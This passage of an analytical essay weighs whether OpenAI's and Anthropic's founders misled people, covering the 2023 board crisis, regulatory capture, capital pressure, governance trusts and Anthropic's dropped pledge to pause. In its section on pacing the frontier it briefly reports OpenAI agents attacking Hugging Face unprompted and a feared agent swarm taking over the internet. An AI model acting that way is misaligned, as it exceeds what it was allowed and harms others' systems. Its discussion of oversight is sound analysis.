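In 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board had the power to dismiss the chief executive if he strayed from the mission. That autumn Sutskever, a board member, privately told fellow member Helen Toner that he was worried about Altman. He also wrote the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever confirmed in court that he had written it (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Toner testified that the board had no single reason for acting, but was concerned about Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to its oversight.

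The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Toner and Tasha McCauley, another director who had voted against him, lost their seats. Sutskever signed the letter calling for Altman's return. He explained in court that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed, so his signature did not withdraw what he had written.

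Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei had also compiled notes on Altman while working at OpenAI. The New Yorker's reporters, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, described the two men's documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". They also discussed potential concerns about fraud in a Lawfare podcast, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), though these all remain allegations.

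Altman told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Molo suggested that people Altman had done business with had called him a liar, Altman answered that he had heard people say so. OpenAI had already commissioned a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which reported in March 2024 that Altman and the old board had lost trust in each other, but that his conduct did not require his removal.

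Sutskever and Amodei have both since founded competing companies, so they might now profit from damage to Altman's reputation. But they wrote their accounts before that, for colleagues rather than customers. They mostly allege that Altman misled people inside OpenAI, which is not the same as lying to the public about safety. However, OpenAI had told the public that a non-profit board would keep the company to its mission, and a board can't do that if the chief executive misleads it. The episode also supports an explanation based on selection, because the directors used the power that the founders had given them for such an occasion, and within a week most of them had left the board.

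Some of Altman's critics have taken positions that could lose them money. Twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Musk's case in April 2025. One of them, Todor Markov, told Fortune (2025), "I actually stand to lose a lot of money if Elon's lawsuit is successful." OpenAI pointed out that some of the twelve now worked at Anthropic. Markov's willingness to lose money is good evidence that he believed what he signed, though he could still have been mistaken about Altman.

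### The charges against Anthropic

Anthropic's founders face similar accusations, but no lawsuit has published their diaries, so outsiders have to rely on what other people remember.

The most serious accusation is that Anthropic led people to believe it would not advance the frontier. In a 2022 podcast, Amodei said that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building much bigger models than other organisations. In private he seems to have gone further. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic, believed that the company had a policy of not pushing the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled that, after a long talk with Amodei in October 2022, he understood that Anthropic would train the strongest models for research but release only second-best ones, and let others move first.

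Anthropic's first two public models fitted that description. Then in March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus and announced that the model beat its rivals on most of the usual tests.

Some employees have since said that Anthropic never made an explicit commitment and only described its priorities at the time. Defenders can also point out that Anthropic openly argued in views it published in 2023 that safety research needs frontier models. The best evidence that Amodei meant what he said in 2022 is that Anthropic held Claude back that year, when releasing it could have made the company famous. A founder who only wanted to sound careful would have been unlikely to give up that opportunity.

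So an honest change of mind is more likely than a lie from the start. But at least two attentive listeners, one of them an investor, came away with a similar impression, and critics say that Anthropic never announced a change. A company that lets its backers keep believing in a promise it has dropped benefits from the promise without keeping it. Amodei did later give a reason for being in front. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that a leading company can do more to pull others towards safer practices, though he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

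The evidence about Anthropic's severance terms is firmer because the terms were written down. Anthropic asked some departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company or reveal that they had signed. In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had similar agreements, and OpenAI dropped them. Anthropic's became public that July, when Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that he knew of them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had recognised that the practice conflicted with its mission and was removing the terms. He said anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic regretted that some earlier agreements "were unclear on this point".

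Habryka called that last remark a straightforward lie. Neel Nanda, a former employee who had signed such an agreement, confirmed that it had explicitly forbidden him to mention it, and that Anthropic had since released him. "Unclear" was at best a poor description of that clause, though McCandlish may have had other agreements in mind. Anthropic corrected the practice and promised not to enforce the old terms, but it acted in public only after an outsider had exposed the practice.

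Leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic have faced credible charges of misleading people who depended on them. The charges against Altman come from more witnesses and include sworn testimony. Anthropic's private emails might improve or damage its reputation if published, but OpenAI's have already faced closer scrutiny.

### Warnings as advertising

The second accusation is that the founders' warnings about AI, which are their best defence, may themselves be good for business. Alexander lists the usual versions. One is that the warnings advertise the product, because an AI clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough to do a company's accounts. Another is that talk of extinction distracts people from plagiarism and the water that data centres use. The most popular is that the warnings help firms achieve regulatory capture, in which they shape rules for their own benefit.

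Regulatory capture is the version of this view with the clearest mechanism. Suppose a law requires every developer of powerful AI to spend $20 million a year on audits. That would cost a lab with $40 billion in revenue 0.05% of it, but a start-up with $50 million in revenue 40%. The large lab might reasonably welcome the law even if it did nothing for safety. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, as the state laws mostly do, but then someone has to decide who counts as small, and the large labs have the lobbyists to influence that decision.

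The suspicion comes from more than one side of politics. *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, blames fear of superintelligence for decisions that make AI more concentrated and less transparent. On the left, Noah's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026) argues that regulation is necessary but should not be left to Anthropic and OpenAI. Albergotti's *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (2026) suggests that spending billions on a race for the most capable models "may not be the best sales pitch". If so, an agreement to slow down would let every lab save money without falling behind the others.

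None of this requires anyone to lie. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they could then sell alcohol without competition. An AI lab can likewise employ some people with moral motives and others with commercial ones, and its chief executive can have both.

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the media, makes this case most carefully. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (Karpf, 2026), written after Jacob Coxon's resignation, he said that the insiders believe what they say, so their fears are not "just marketing hype", but that other people need not believe them. A week later, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he granted that Amodei's concern was probably genuine. But he argued that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic,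 and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

### Alexander's rebuttal

Alexander thinks that all the stories about corporate plots are "clearly false", and gives three reasons.

Alexander begins with experts who don't work for the labs and are just as worried. In the 2024 survey he cites, 72% of researchers wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority, and a majority saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. In the 2023 round, the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from about 38% to 51%, depending on how the question was worded. Most of the people invited did not reply, and those who were worried may have been more likely to answer. Still, even 38% is far too many to explain by the labs' marketing. Alexander's claim that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company is weaker, since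 Hinton had worked at Google for about ten years.

His next argument is that the labs' leaders gave these warnings before they had companies. The record of Amodei's 2013 conversation supports this, as does a February 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Altman's later statements are harder to interpret. By November 2023 he was saying that he did not think everyone would go extinct. If frightening people sold AI, he had little reason to stop as OpenAI's sales grew. A cynic could answer that fear helped recruit worried researchers and that reassurance is more useful for selling to everyone else. His statements are consistent with that explanation, but also with his becoming less afraid once he had seen how the technology behaved.

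The third argument is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb", because a company that tells the public its product might kill everyone invites lawsuits, frightens customers and encourages laws that could close it down. Senator Bernie Sanders answered Coxon's warning with plans for a ban on superintelligence, not a licence for Anthropic. If talk of extinction were good advertising, the richest sellers of AI would probably have used it, but they have mostly avoided it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought them overhyped, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia said he had never worried about the technology.

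Together these arguments refute the claim that the labs invented the danger. They are less effective against Karpf, who accepts that Amodei is afraid, because someone can be sincere and still keep concluding that the world needs the rules his own company can most easily follow.

The labs' lobbying is a better test of capture than their fears, and the record is unexpected. In July 2023 Amodei asked the US Senate for mandatory testing and audits. The next year Anthropic asked California to remove parts of SB 1047 that would have let the state enforce safety rules before any harm occurred, arguing that nobody yet knew the best practices. In 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark warned that New York's RAISE Act posed "a real risk to smaller companies", although the bill covered only developers that spent over $100 million on computing for their models. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, called this scaremongering.

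A firm that wanted strict rules in order to hurt its smaller rivals would not have fought those provisions. These cases are therefore evidence against the usual claim of regulatory capture, but they don't reflect well on Anthropic. It had told the Senate it wanted strict rules, yet it seems to have had the more ordinary business interest in light ones. Anthropic did later support the New York law.

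### The call to pace the frontier

In September 2026, about two months before Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published the appeal that provoked Karpf. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that labs must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm might take over much of the internet.

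Amodei proposed that each lab give independent evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, that labs in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators that access. Amodei said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because the models were so weak that studying them for signs of deception would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria, whereas current models could teach researchers a great deal.

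The argument is reasonable, but it also means that the right time to slow down came when Anthropic was in the lead. Karpf doubted that evaluators could stay independent if they hoped to work at Anthropic or were paid by its investors. He added that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cited as a precedent, have government authority, and he compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron.

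Other critics focused on what the labs did next. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, a LessWrong post of 28 September, rahulxyz (2026) complained that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released stronger models since agreeing to pace themselves. rahulxyz added that their chief executives had signed the 2023 statement on extinction and then sped up, and concluded that people should ignore what the labs say about risk.

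The releases did not break Amodei's word, because he had written that pacing "does not mean halting" training and that progress would still seem fast. But a promise that lets a lab keep releasing better models is very hard to break, so it is worth little until somebody attaches a number to it. Outsiders can't tell from release dates alone how much faster a lab would otherwise have gone. A lab could publish how long each model spent in testing, or let its evaluators report whether they had asked for more time and been refused. Outsiders could then compare testing times before and after the appeal.

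Amodei's second essay, in November, gave some specifics. He proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI may take over its own development, and regulate how fast frontier AI advances. He also wanted states to be free to pass stricter laws, and said that obeying the rules should not protect a company from being sued for harm. Firms that capture their regulators usually ask for the opposite of those last two points. If Anthropic lobbies for them when Congress writes a bill, that will be fairly strong evidence against Karpf's view.

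Amodei also claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz partly agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and sometimes has no choice. He also objects that Anthropic could set a good example from second place, and that its lead makes everyone else hurry.

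### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Most public argument about the founders starts from a broken promise, which is close to useless for distinguishing between naivety, deception and selection. Suppose an investigator thinks these are equally likely to be the main explanation for a lab's conduct, and then learns that the lab broke a promise. If the chance of this was 90% under naivety and 95% under each of the others, her probability for naivety falls from 33% to 32%, and her probabilities for deception and selection each rise to 34%.

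Then she finds a note in which the founder told a friend, the same week as the promise, that it would never last. If such a note would turn up in 50% of cases of deception, 10% of cases of selection and 2% of cases of naivety, the probability of deception rises to about 81%. These figures are invented, but any sensible ones would give a similar contrast.

Real notes are seldom so plain. The investigator has to ask who was meant to read them, since Altman sent his 2015 email to a possible donor and Brockman wrote his diary for himself. Sacrifices need the same care. Anthropic gave up a good deal by holding back Claude in 2022, but a company gives up little by inviting in evaluators it can also dismiss. Early statements are the best evidence about warnings but weaker evidence about promises, because few people make promises on behalf of a company that doesn't exist yet.

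| Evidence | If founders were naive | If founders deceived people | If selection was the cause | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A broken promise | Likely | Likely | Likely | No |
| A warning or rule that happens to help the company | Possible | Likely | Likely, since labs with unhelpful views fall behind | Hardly |
| Private statements when they made the promise | They match the public ones | They show doubts, or a plan to drop the promise | They could show either | Yes, naivety from deception |
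| Costly acts | Founders make real sacrifices until the price surprises them | Founders make cheap sacrifices and advertise them | Those who make large sacrifices leave or fall behind | Yes, if the cost was large and the founders could have avoided it |
| Statements from before they had any stake | They expressed the same fears | The fears appear when they become useful | Early views varied, and people with convenient ones stayed | Yes for warnings, less so for promises |
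| A change of leader | A wiser leader keeps more promises | An honest leader keeps more promises | The new leader soon behaves like the old one | Yes, selection from the other two |

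## How the need for capital and computing power bears on the judgement

Some of the industry's critics think selection explains almost everything about the labs. On this view, the cost of frontier models determines how a lab behaves, and its founders' character matters very little.

### The selection argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Frontier models cost billions of dollars, and the price keeps rising.
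2. Most of the people and companies that can pay it want a return.
3. A lab that refuses their terms gets less compute and falls behind. It then loses customers, staff and any influence over other labs.
4. The labs still at the frontier are therefore the ones that accepted the terms.

Nobody has to be greedy for this to happen, and a lab can fall behind without refusing much money. Suppose two labs start with the same amount of compute. One takes all the money on offer and can triple its compute every year, while the other turns down a third of the money and can only double its compute. After five years, the first lab has 243 times the compute it started with and the second has 32 times, or about an eighth as much.

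In July 2025 Wired published a leaked memo in which Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, told staff that the company would seek money from Gulf states, though he expected this to enrich dictators. He argued that the money would greatly help Anthropic stay at the frontier. He wrote that never letting a bad person benefit from the company's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined the next funding round.

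Investors cared less about a return when the sums were small. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, shared its founders' fears. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who led the second round and whose business collapsed later that year, was said to share them too. But there were too few billionaires with these fears to provide the larger sums needed later.

### Karen Hao's version

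The journalist Karen Hao thought of OpenAI as the good guys when she first reported on it. By the time she wrote *Empire of AI* (2025), she had come to believe that the industry's idea of success requires so much compute, data, energy, water and badly paid labour that only a handful of global companies can take part. She compares these companies to empires.

According to a summary of the book by Prometheus Root, everyone who left OpenAI over safety needed capital and compute to compete, and getting them required the same compromises that had made them leave. Anthropic fits this description well. Amodei told Fortune that when he and his colleagues started the company, they "didn't have any idea about how we would make money". Its costs are now among the highest in the industry.

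Ilya Sutskever is a less clear example. In 2024 he left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, which promised to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. By the end of 2025 investors had given it about $3 billion on those terms, so a famous scientist could raise a lot of money without customers. But Anthropic and OpenAI had each raised far more, and Sutskever was already saying the plan might change.

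In *Cracking the 'Empire of AI'*, an interview with Brodsky, Hao described the pursuit of scale as a belief OpenAI's leaders shared, and she does not think anything forced the founders into it. Sutskever thought a large enough neural network would eventually develop humanlike intelligence, Sam Altman saw scaling as the fastest route to dominance, and Greg Brockman worked out how to do it. Other researchers made different choices. An international consortium documented the sources of the text it used to train the language model BLOOM, and Mozilla built a speech recogniser from recordings people had agreed to donate.

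Neither project threatened OpenAI's lead, and anyone who believes in selection will say this proves them right. Hao could answer that the projects fell behind only by OpenAI's definition of success. On her account, OpenAI's founders chose a goal they could reach only with enormous amounts of money, and the money then limited their other choices.

### The money and the promises

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to Your AI Reference's *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (2026). The company said then that it was worth $852 billion, and by late May Anthropic had overtaken it at $965 billion, as Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR. The largest sums look like this beside the promises and safeguards of the time:

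| Date | Money | Promise or safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | |
| 2015 | $1 billion pledged, of which donors gave roughly $135 million | A non-profit with no need to make a return |
| 2019 | $1 billion from Microsoft | A for-profit arm under the non-profit's control, with a cap on investors' returns |
| 2023 | A reported $10 billion more from Microsoft | The non-profit's board dismisses Altman, who returns within five days |
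| October 2025 | New shares: Microsoft about 27%, the non-profit 26% | The cap goes, and the non-profit keeps control |
| March 2026 | $122 billion | Non-profit control continues |
| **Anthropic** | | |
| 2021 | $124 million | A company for AI safety and research |
| 2022 | $580 million | Anthropic holds back its first Claude model |
| 2023 | Up to $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google | A pledge to pause if safeguards fall behind |
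| February 2026 | $30 billion | The pledge to pause goes |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | Amodei calls for binding rules in June |
| November 2026 | About $119.5 billion from the stock-market offering and private sale | A trust elects most directors, and founders hold 50.1% of most other votes |

The labs weakened several promises as the sums of money grew, but this doesn't show that the money was the cause. The models were also becoming more capable, and the labs were learning which of their early plans had been unrealistic.

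The terms of the deals are better evidence. SoftBank, the Japanese group that led a $40 billion investment in OpenAI in 2025, disclosed that it could halve that sum if OpenAI did not reorganise by the end of the year. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google, one of Anthropic's backers, can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. Contracts like these let investors put pressure on a lab even if they have no voting rights.

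Suppliers can too. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing to go public disclosed $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and thinks it will need more.

He also points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of it. So far the company has needed little of its investors' money, but it has made promises that depend on enormous future sales. If the $800 billion fell due evenly over ten years, its cash would cover about 20 months of payments without any revenue. It could therefore afford to pause training for several months while it went on selling its existing models, but it could not easily decide to stay small.

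### OpenAI's non-profit and its profit cap

The directors of a charity must serve its purpose, which is why OpenAI's non-profit board could dismiss Altman in 2023. The dismissal did not last because Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, had offered to hire the staff who were threatening to leave, so the board could have won the argument and still lost nearly all its employees.

The non-profit did better in 2025, keeping control of OpenAI because state officials with no shares in the company could enforce that control. OpenAI had announced a plan to turn the non-profit into a large shareholder without control. OpenAI first had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. After talks with them, it agreed to leave the non-profit in charge. The attorneys general also required the company's directors to consider only the mission,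 and not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security.

The profit cap had no such protectors. Under the 2019 arrangement, the first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment, and anything above the limits would go to the non-profit. A cap that high would matter only if OpenAI became one of the richest companies in history, which was the situation the founders designed it for.

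Investors would also most want the cap removed in that situation. Altman told staff in May 2025 that a cap had made sense when one project seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not with many strong companies competing. OpenAI removed the cap that October and gave the non-profit ordinary shares instead.

To see what the non-profit gave up, suppose the caps on everyone else had added up to a hypothetical $500 billion. If OpenAI were worth $400 billion, the non-profit would have got nothing under the caps, but a 26% share would be worth $104 billion. If OpenAI were worth $1.25 trillion, the non-profit would have got $750 billion under the caps, against $325 billion from its shares. Any cap would give a similar pattern. The exchange left the non-profit better off if OpenAI did moderately well and much worse off if OpenAI did as well as its founders hoped.

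### What a public benefit corporation can do

Both companies are now public benefit corporations. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's directors must weigh profit against its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and must also consider the people the company affects.

This mainly protects directors who want to be careful. If they delay a profitable model for safety's sake, a shareholder will find it hard to sue them. But directors who release the model can also say they balanced everything, and courts rarely second-guess a decision by informed directors with no personal interest in it. Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over the balance, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Someone harmed by a model has no right to sue on these grounds.

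A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. Elon Musk's xAI began as one but had dropped the status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' vote

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a more ambitious safeguard. It owns one special share, which lets its trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees are not supposed to have a financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026). Anthropic must also tell the trust in advance about certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

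The trust has not always used its power. In early October 2026, loops found that one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board had been empty since May. That left the trust's directors with three of the six filled seats, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. The agreement setting out the trustees' powers was not public. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German-language version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque.

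Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, identifies the four current trustees as the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They may be excellent judges of whether executives are being honest with them, but they would depend heavily on Anthropic's staff or outside evaluators to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

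The more serious weakness is that, according to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. If the trustees wanted to stop a model that the founders and staff wanted to release, the trustees would lose, even though this is the kind of disagreement for which Anthropic needs an independent trust. OpenAI's board lost to its chief executive and staff in much the same way, though Anthropic has at least written the rule down beforehand.

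Anthropic's other new safeguard is a single share held by a company that belongs to the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the trust's directors, and issuing more shares can't dilute it. If most of the founders can't agree, its votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have belonged to their company for 90 days. After that, the board's directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which slows a takeover, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains.

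The founders' share protects Anthropic from impatient investors, but it also gives the founders more power, which is a problem if the danger is that they will talk themselves into taking risks. Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic is also exempt from some Nasdaq rules on independence, and it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors.

Each founder has promised to give away 80% of their shares. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million, and that 847 million shares are about 5% of the company. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a founder's holding would be worth roughly $20 billion, of which they would give away about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion. The pledge is generous, but it may do little to reduce the temptation to race, because a founder who means to spend $16 billion on curing diseases has a good reason to want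 the shares to be worth that much.

### How Anthropic's pledge to pause changed

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required Anthropic to introduce stricter safeguards before going further if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the central sentence, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind.

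The pledge always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for GovAI, traces how the footnote containing it changed. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

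Anthropic loosened other requirements too. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that in 2024 the company extended the time allowed between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to improve their methods. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it decided that its next security standard, ASL-3, need not protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

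*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made that accusation when that model came out. Anthropic had a technical reason for each change to its safety policy, as NASA's engineers did before the Challenger disaster. But some of the changes made the policy stricter. In 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for AI that can speed up AI research, and the current version forbids agreements that stop former staff from raising safety concerns.

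The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic removed the pledge to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons.

The thresholds had turned out to be vague. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

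Governments had also done less than Anthropic expected. In 2023 it had hoped that by the time models were dangerous enough to need the strictest safeguards, the world would see the danger and help. Some of those safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody could yet protect a model against the most capable state hackers.

The new policy adds the builders' familiar argument that if a careful lab pauses alone, it only leaves the race to less careful ones. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the pledge because it expected the burden of keeping it to become too great, before it had to bear that burden.

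The company now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to keep its existing protections, publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and set public safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". In some cases outsiders must review the reports. Since April the trust has been able to request such a review and must approve the reviewers.

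Anthropic still promises to delay under some conditions. If it has a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will hold the model back until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If its lead were four months and the safety work needed nine, Anthropic could go ahead after four months with five months of the work undone.

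Williams and Freund at first disliked the revision, mainly because dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a dangerous model. An actual pause would also have warned the world in a way that a report could not. They feared that other companies would weaken their own policies and use Anthropic as an excuse. They also noted that Anthropic had let people believe the old pledge was binding and would still mostly judge its own progress.

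They came to take a more favourable view. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought an honest policy was better than a promise it would not keep. The old rules also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger a pause. But they argued that if the real problem was competition, Anthropic should be pushing much harder for regulation. By June Amodei was calling for binding rules, which partly answers that criticism.

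An Anthropic board member defended the change by saying the company should not be "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew the Sirens' song would tempt him to steer towards them. A pledge to pause is useful for a similar reason, since a lab may be tempted to keep going if pausing is costly. Dropping the pledge because of that possible cost removes the safeguard against that temptation.

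Anthropic's best reply is that a pause by one lab may protect nobody if its rivals carry on. That is a serious argument, but Anthropic already knew in 2023 that it had competitors. Its own account of what it had hoped governments would do suggests that it was naive about politics at least as much as it was under pressure from investors.

### What selection cannot easily explain

Within days of dropping the pledge, Anthropic refused to relax its limits on the Pentagon's use of its models. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic could have lost business from other companies that sell to the military. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* records that a court called the designation unlawful retaliation that August, but Anthropic couldn't have known this would happen when it refused.

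On the simplest version of the selection argument, a lab will not refuse lucrative work, or investors will desert it if it does. Investors instead more than doubled Anthropic's valuation between February and May. A defender of the argument can reply that the Pentagon contract itself was worth at most $200 million, so refusing it cost little for a company with billions in revenue. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the original claim. If labs can refuse some lucrative work and stay at the frontier, their leaders' characters matter in choosing what to refuse.

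At least one admirer of the refusal had reservations about it. In *Missing from the Future*, jodi7768, who was reading Hao's book at the time, thought Amodei looked sincere but also found it reasonable that private companies should not dictate government policy.

Labs under similar pressure have also made different choices about the Pentagon's terms and about whether to release a chatbot in 2022. Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy for catastrophic risks, and Williams and Freund count 11 others that have since adopted something similar. The need for money alone does not easily explain why one lab went first or why the others followed.

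Money seems to determine how many labs can stay at the frontier, but it is less clear that it removes the careful ones first. Mustafa Suleyman left Google and co-founded Inflection AI, which raised about $1.5 billion and sold a friendly chatbot. Inflection was willing to be commercial, but it ran out of ways to compete with larger companies, and in 2024 Suleyman and most of its staff moved to Microsoft. Anthropic warns about its own products more than any other large lab, and in November 2026 it was worth more than OpenAI.

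Investors have also accepted much less control than the argument assumes. Anthropic told buyers of its shares that they generally could not affect the outcome of any shareholder vote, and they still paid a record sum. Limits on shareholders' voting power are common in the technology industry. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Investors will evidently give up votes if they expect to make money anyway. That leaves founders free to make an occasional careful decision, though perhaps not to give up on growth.

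The argument's hardest problem is that Amodei and his fellow founders chose scaling on scientific grounds before they looked for people who could pay for it. In an interview with Fortune (2023), Amodei said that he and several colleagues at OpenAI had believed more strongly than most people there that models would keep improving with more compute, with "almost no end to this". They also believed that scaling alone was not enough to make models safe. They held these views after building GPT-2 and GPT-3, when few investors were asking for larger language models, so investors did not push them into scaling.

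Once scaling worked, rivals copied it, and the pressure became real for everyone. So selection may explain the labs well since about 2023 but explain poorly how the race began.

### Whether scale excuses the founders

Founders weaken their own "better us than them" case for building AI when they say the need for capital and computing power left them no choice. If that need forces every frontier lab to behave the same way, a careful lab achieves nothing by being there. If a careful lab can behave differently, its leaders are responsible when it behaves like the rest.

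The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer* quotes Amodei as saying that if a company's leader is not sincere, "it's not going to work". Yet Anthropic explains in its revised safety policy that even a sincere lab can't keep certain promises while others race. Both statements can be true if sincerity is necessary but not sufficient. In that case, a leader's sincerity is no reason for the public to relax, because the lab may still need outside rules.

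The excuse also depends on when a founder joined. OpenAI's founders learned only after they started that donations would not be enough, and they deserve some sympathy for changing a plan that had become impossible. Anthropic's founders could not have predicted the exact sums in 2021, but they already knew what kind of backers a frontier lab would need, so they accepted the cost of scaling when they started.

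The need for capital and computing power is a better excuse for some later decisions than for others. A lab can't set the industry's pace or build defences against a hostile state by itself. But it can fill an empty board seat, publish its trust agreement or tell investors when it drops a promise, none of which would take much compute.

Pressure from investors is now a weaker excuse than pressure from rivals. Anthropic's founders can outvote their shareholders, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, and it had $131 billion in reserve before its shares went on sale. A non-profit still controls OpenAI. But Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its competitors if this fails. He also concludes that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators but will not slow down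 unless the rest of the industry does.

A lab that says it must scale to keep up with its rivals should be asking for rules that bind them as well as itself. Anthropic asked California to weaken such rules in 2024 but was asking for stronger ones by 2026. The pressure to race existed in both years, so the founders can't blame the 2024 request on the need for scale alone.

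## Whether smaller academic settings would have limited the risks

Until 2014, universities produced more of the world's notable AI models than companies did. If the most powerful AI had stayed in universities, its builders would have had no investors and far less compute, so they could hardly have raced as AI companies do now. Some people, including Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI work, think the world would have been safer.

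### What AI could have been instead

Hassabis told The Guardian in 2025 that he would have left AI "in the lab for longer" and made more systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins (interview reprinted in Fanatical Futurist, *Hassabis thinks the AI revolution will be 10x bigger and faster*, 2025). In a conversation at Stanford published by McDowell (2026), he said that if he could have chosen freely, he would have built AGI in a research facility, "perhaps like a CERN". CERN is the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states jointly founded in 1954 and still fund.

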